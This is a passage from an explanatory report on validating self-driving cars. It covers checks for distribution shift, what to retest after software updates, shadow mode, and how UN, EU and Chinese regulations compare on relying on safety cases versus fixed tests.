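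Manufacturers can also check whether current traffic still resembles the test data. *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) compared two public datasets of motorway driving. A classifier trained to tell which dataset a sample came from was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 50%, no better than guessing, when both sets of samples came from the same dataset. The difference between the datasets reduced the accuracy of learned lane-change predictors by up to 70%. A manufacturer could compare last month's fleet data with its validation data in the same way. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that common traffic has not changed, but pedestrians in dark coats may appear in too few samples to affect the result.

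If field data contradict the safety argument, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* proposes restricting the operating conditions or withdrawing the system until a new argument is ready. Good results can justify looser restrictions, but only after engineers repeat the analysis for the new conditions.

### What to retest after an update

A safety case helps with updates because it shows which evidence depends on the changed part:

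| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Staged crossings, checks of simulated images, the monitor's catch rate | Braking tests, frequency of crossings |
| New planner | Simulated crossings and their checks on the track | Detector results, if the car approaches crossings as before |
| New or moved camera | Every test that uses its images | Braking tests |
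| Rain added to the ODD | Detection, braking, frequencies | Results for dry roads |

The monitor's catch rate is in the first row because retraining changes which pedestrians the detector misses. Suppose the monitor catches nine of ten late reports, and an update to the detector removes exactly those nine. The detector now makes a tenth as many late reports, but the monitor catches none of them, so the car is no safer than before. Multiplying the detector's tenfold reduction by the monitor's earlier one would wrongly make the car appear ten times safer than it was before the update.

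When engineers update a learned component, they have to check that an improvement in one respect hasn't caused an unacceptable decline in another. If they run the old and new versions on 10,000 recorded crossings, the new one might detect eight pedestrians the old one missed but miss two the old one detected. The safety case should list both the eight improvements and the two new failures, because a net gain of six doesn't show that anything got worse.

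Some manufacturers run new software in customers' cars without letting it steer or brake. Aslam and colleagues note that Tesla announced such a "shadow mode" after a fatal crash in 2016. Shadow mode exposes the software to a great deal of real traffic, but, as in log replay, its decisions do not affect what happens next.

Where it applies, UN Regulation 156 on software updates also requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything the approval authority has approved and, if so, to go back to that authority.

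### What current rules ask for

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022, new edition in draft | Validation targets and monitoring after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | A safety argument for the learned parts, including their data |
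| ISO/TS 5083 | Published 2025 | Guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and 4 systems |
| UL 4600 | First published 2020 | A safety case, without prescribed road tests or pass marks |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted June 2026 | Audit, safety case, credible tests, monitoring |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Adopted 2022 | Audit, tests, credible simulation, reporting |
| GB 44721-2026 (China) | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Audit, safety case, confirmatory tests |

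The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, in two versions for two groups of countries. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle approved in one country that applies the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition.

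Reports differ on when the rules take effect. A UN official quoted by The Korea Herald expects January 2027, while the Emirates news agency WAM says they take effect about a month after adoption (*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must show that their methods are credible, including track and road tests as well as simulators. They must also report critical and significant occurrences after release. A guidance document is to explain how to assess simulators and safety cases, and much of the regulation's strictness in practice will depend on it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global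 Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the document as a draft for the working party's September session.

WAM reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Nobody knows the crash rate of competent, attentive drivers, so a manufacturer has to argue for a substitute figure to use this as an acceptance criterion. The EU regulation suggests an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The failure-free formula requires 30 million hours without a death to show this at 95% confidence, which is 34 years of nonstop driving by 100 cars.

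US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need prior federal approval of the driving software. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN vote doesn't change this by itself, since each country still has to go through its own regulatory process. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for views on the UN draft and how it might relate to future US action, but this is a consultation and not yet a plan for a rule.

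China's mandatory standard for automated driving systems covers Level 3 and 4 vehicles but not automated parking. It was published on 30 July 2026 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). The standard requires simulation, track and road tests during development. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, it also adds a uniform system of test scenarios and more detailed technical requirements than the UN rules.

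### Safety arguments or fixed tests

The UN rules rely mainly on the manufacturer's argument. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said in March 2026 that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. The usual reason, given in the law firm Shoosmiths' summary *UN automated driving regulation*, is that no single validation method is enough for such complex systems.

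A fixed list of tests also encourages manufacturers to prepare for those tests. If developers know all 30 crossings on a list, they can adjust the software until it passes every one, and the result then provides little evidence about other crossings. A safety argument can be tailored to the system, so a car without lidar needs different evidence from a car with it.

But the manufacturer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. It also chooses the evidence, and a reviewer may not notice a missing hazard in thousands of pages. Two authorities may also judge the same case differently, which is awkward when one country has to accept another's approval. Fixed tests treat all manufacturers alike, and anyone can repeat them. Speaking to 肖, Sifakis objected that US companies publish their own statistics without clear rules for how to prove safety. He expects China's compliance tests to be an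 advantage in the long run, even if they slow development.

Authorities can combine the two by choosing the test cases themselves, at random, after the manufacturer has frozen the software. If a car fails in one of ten dusk crossings, 30 randomly chosen crossings have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in one of 1,000, the chance is 3%. Thirty random tests can therefore show that a safety case is badly wrong, but the claim that failures are rare still depends on the manufacturer's argument and on what happens after release.
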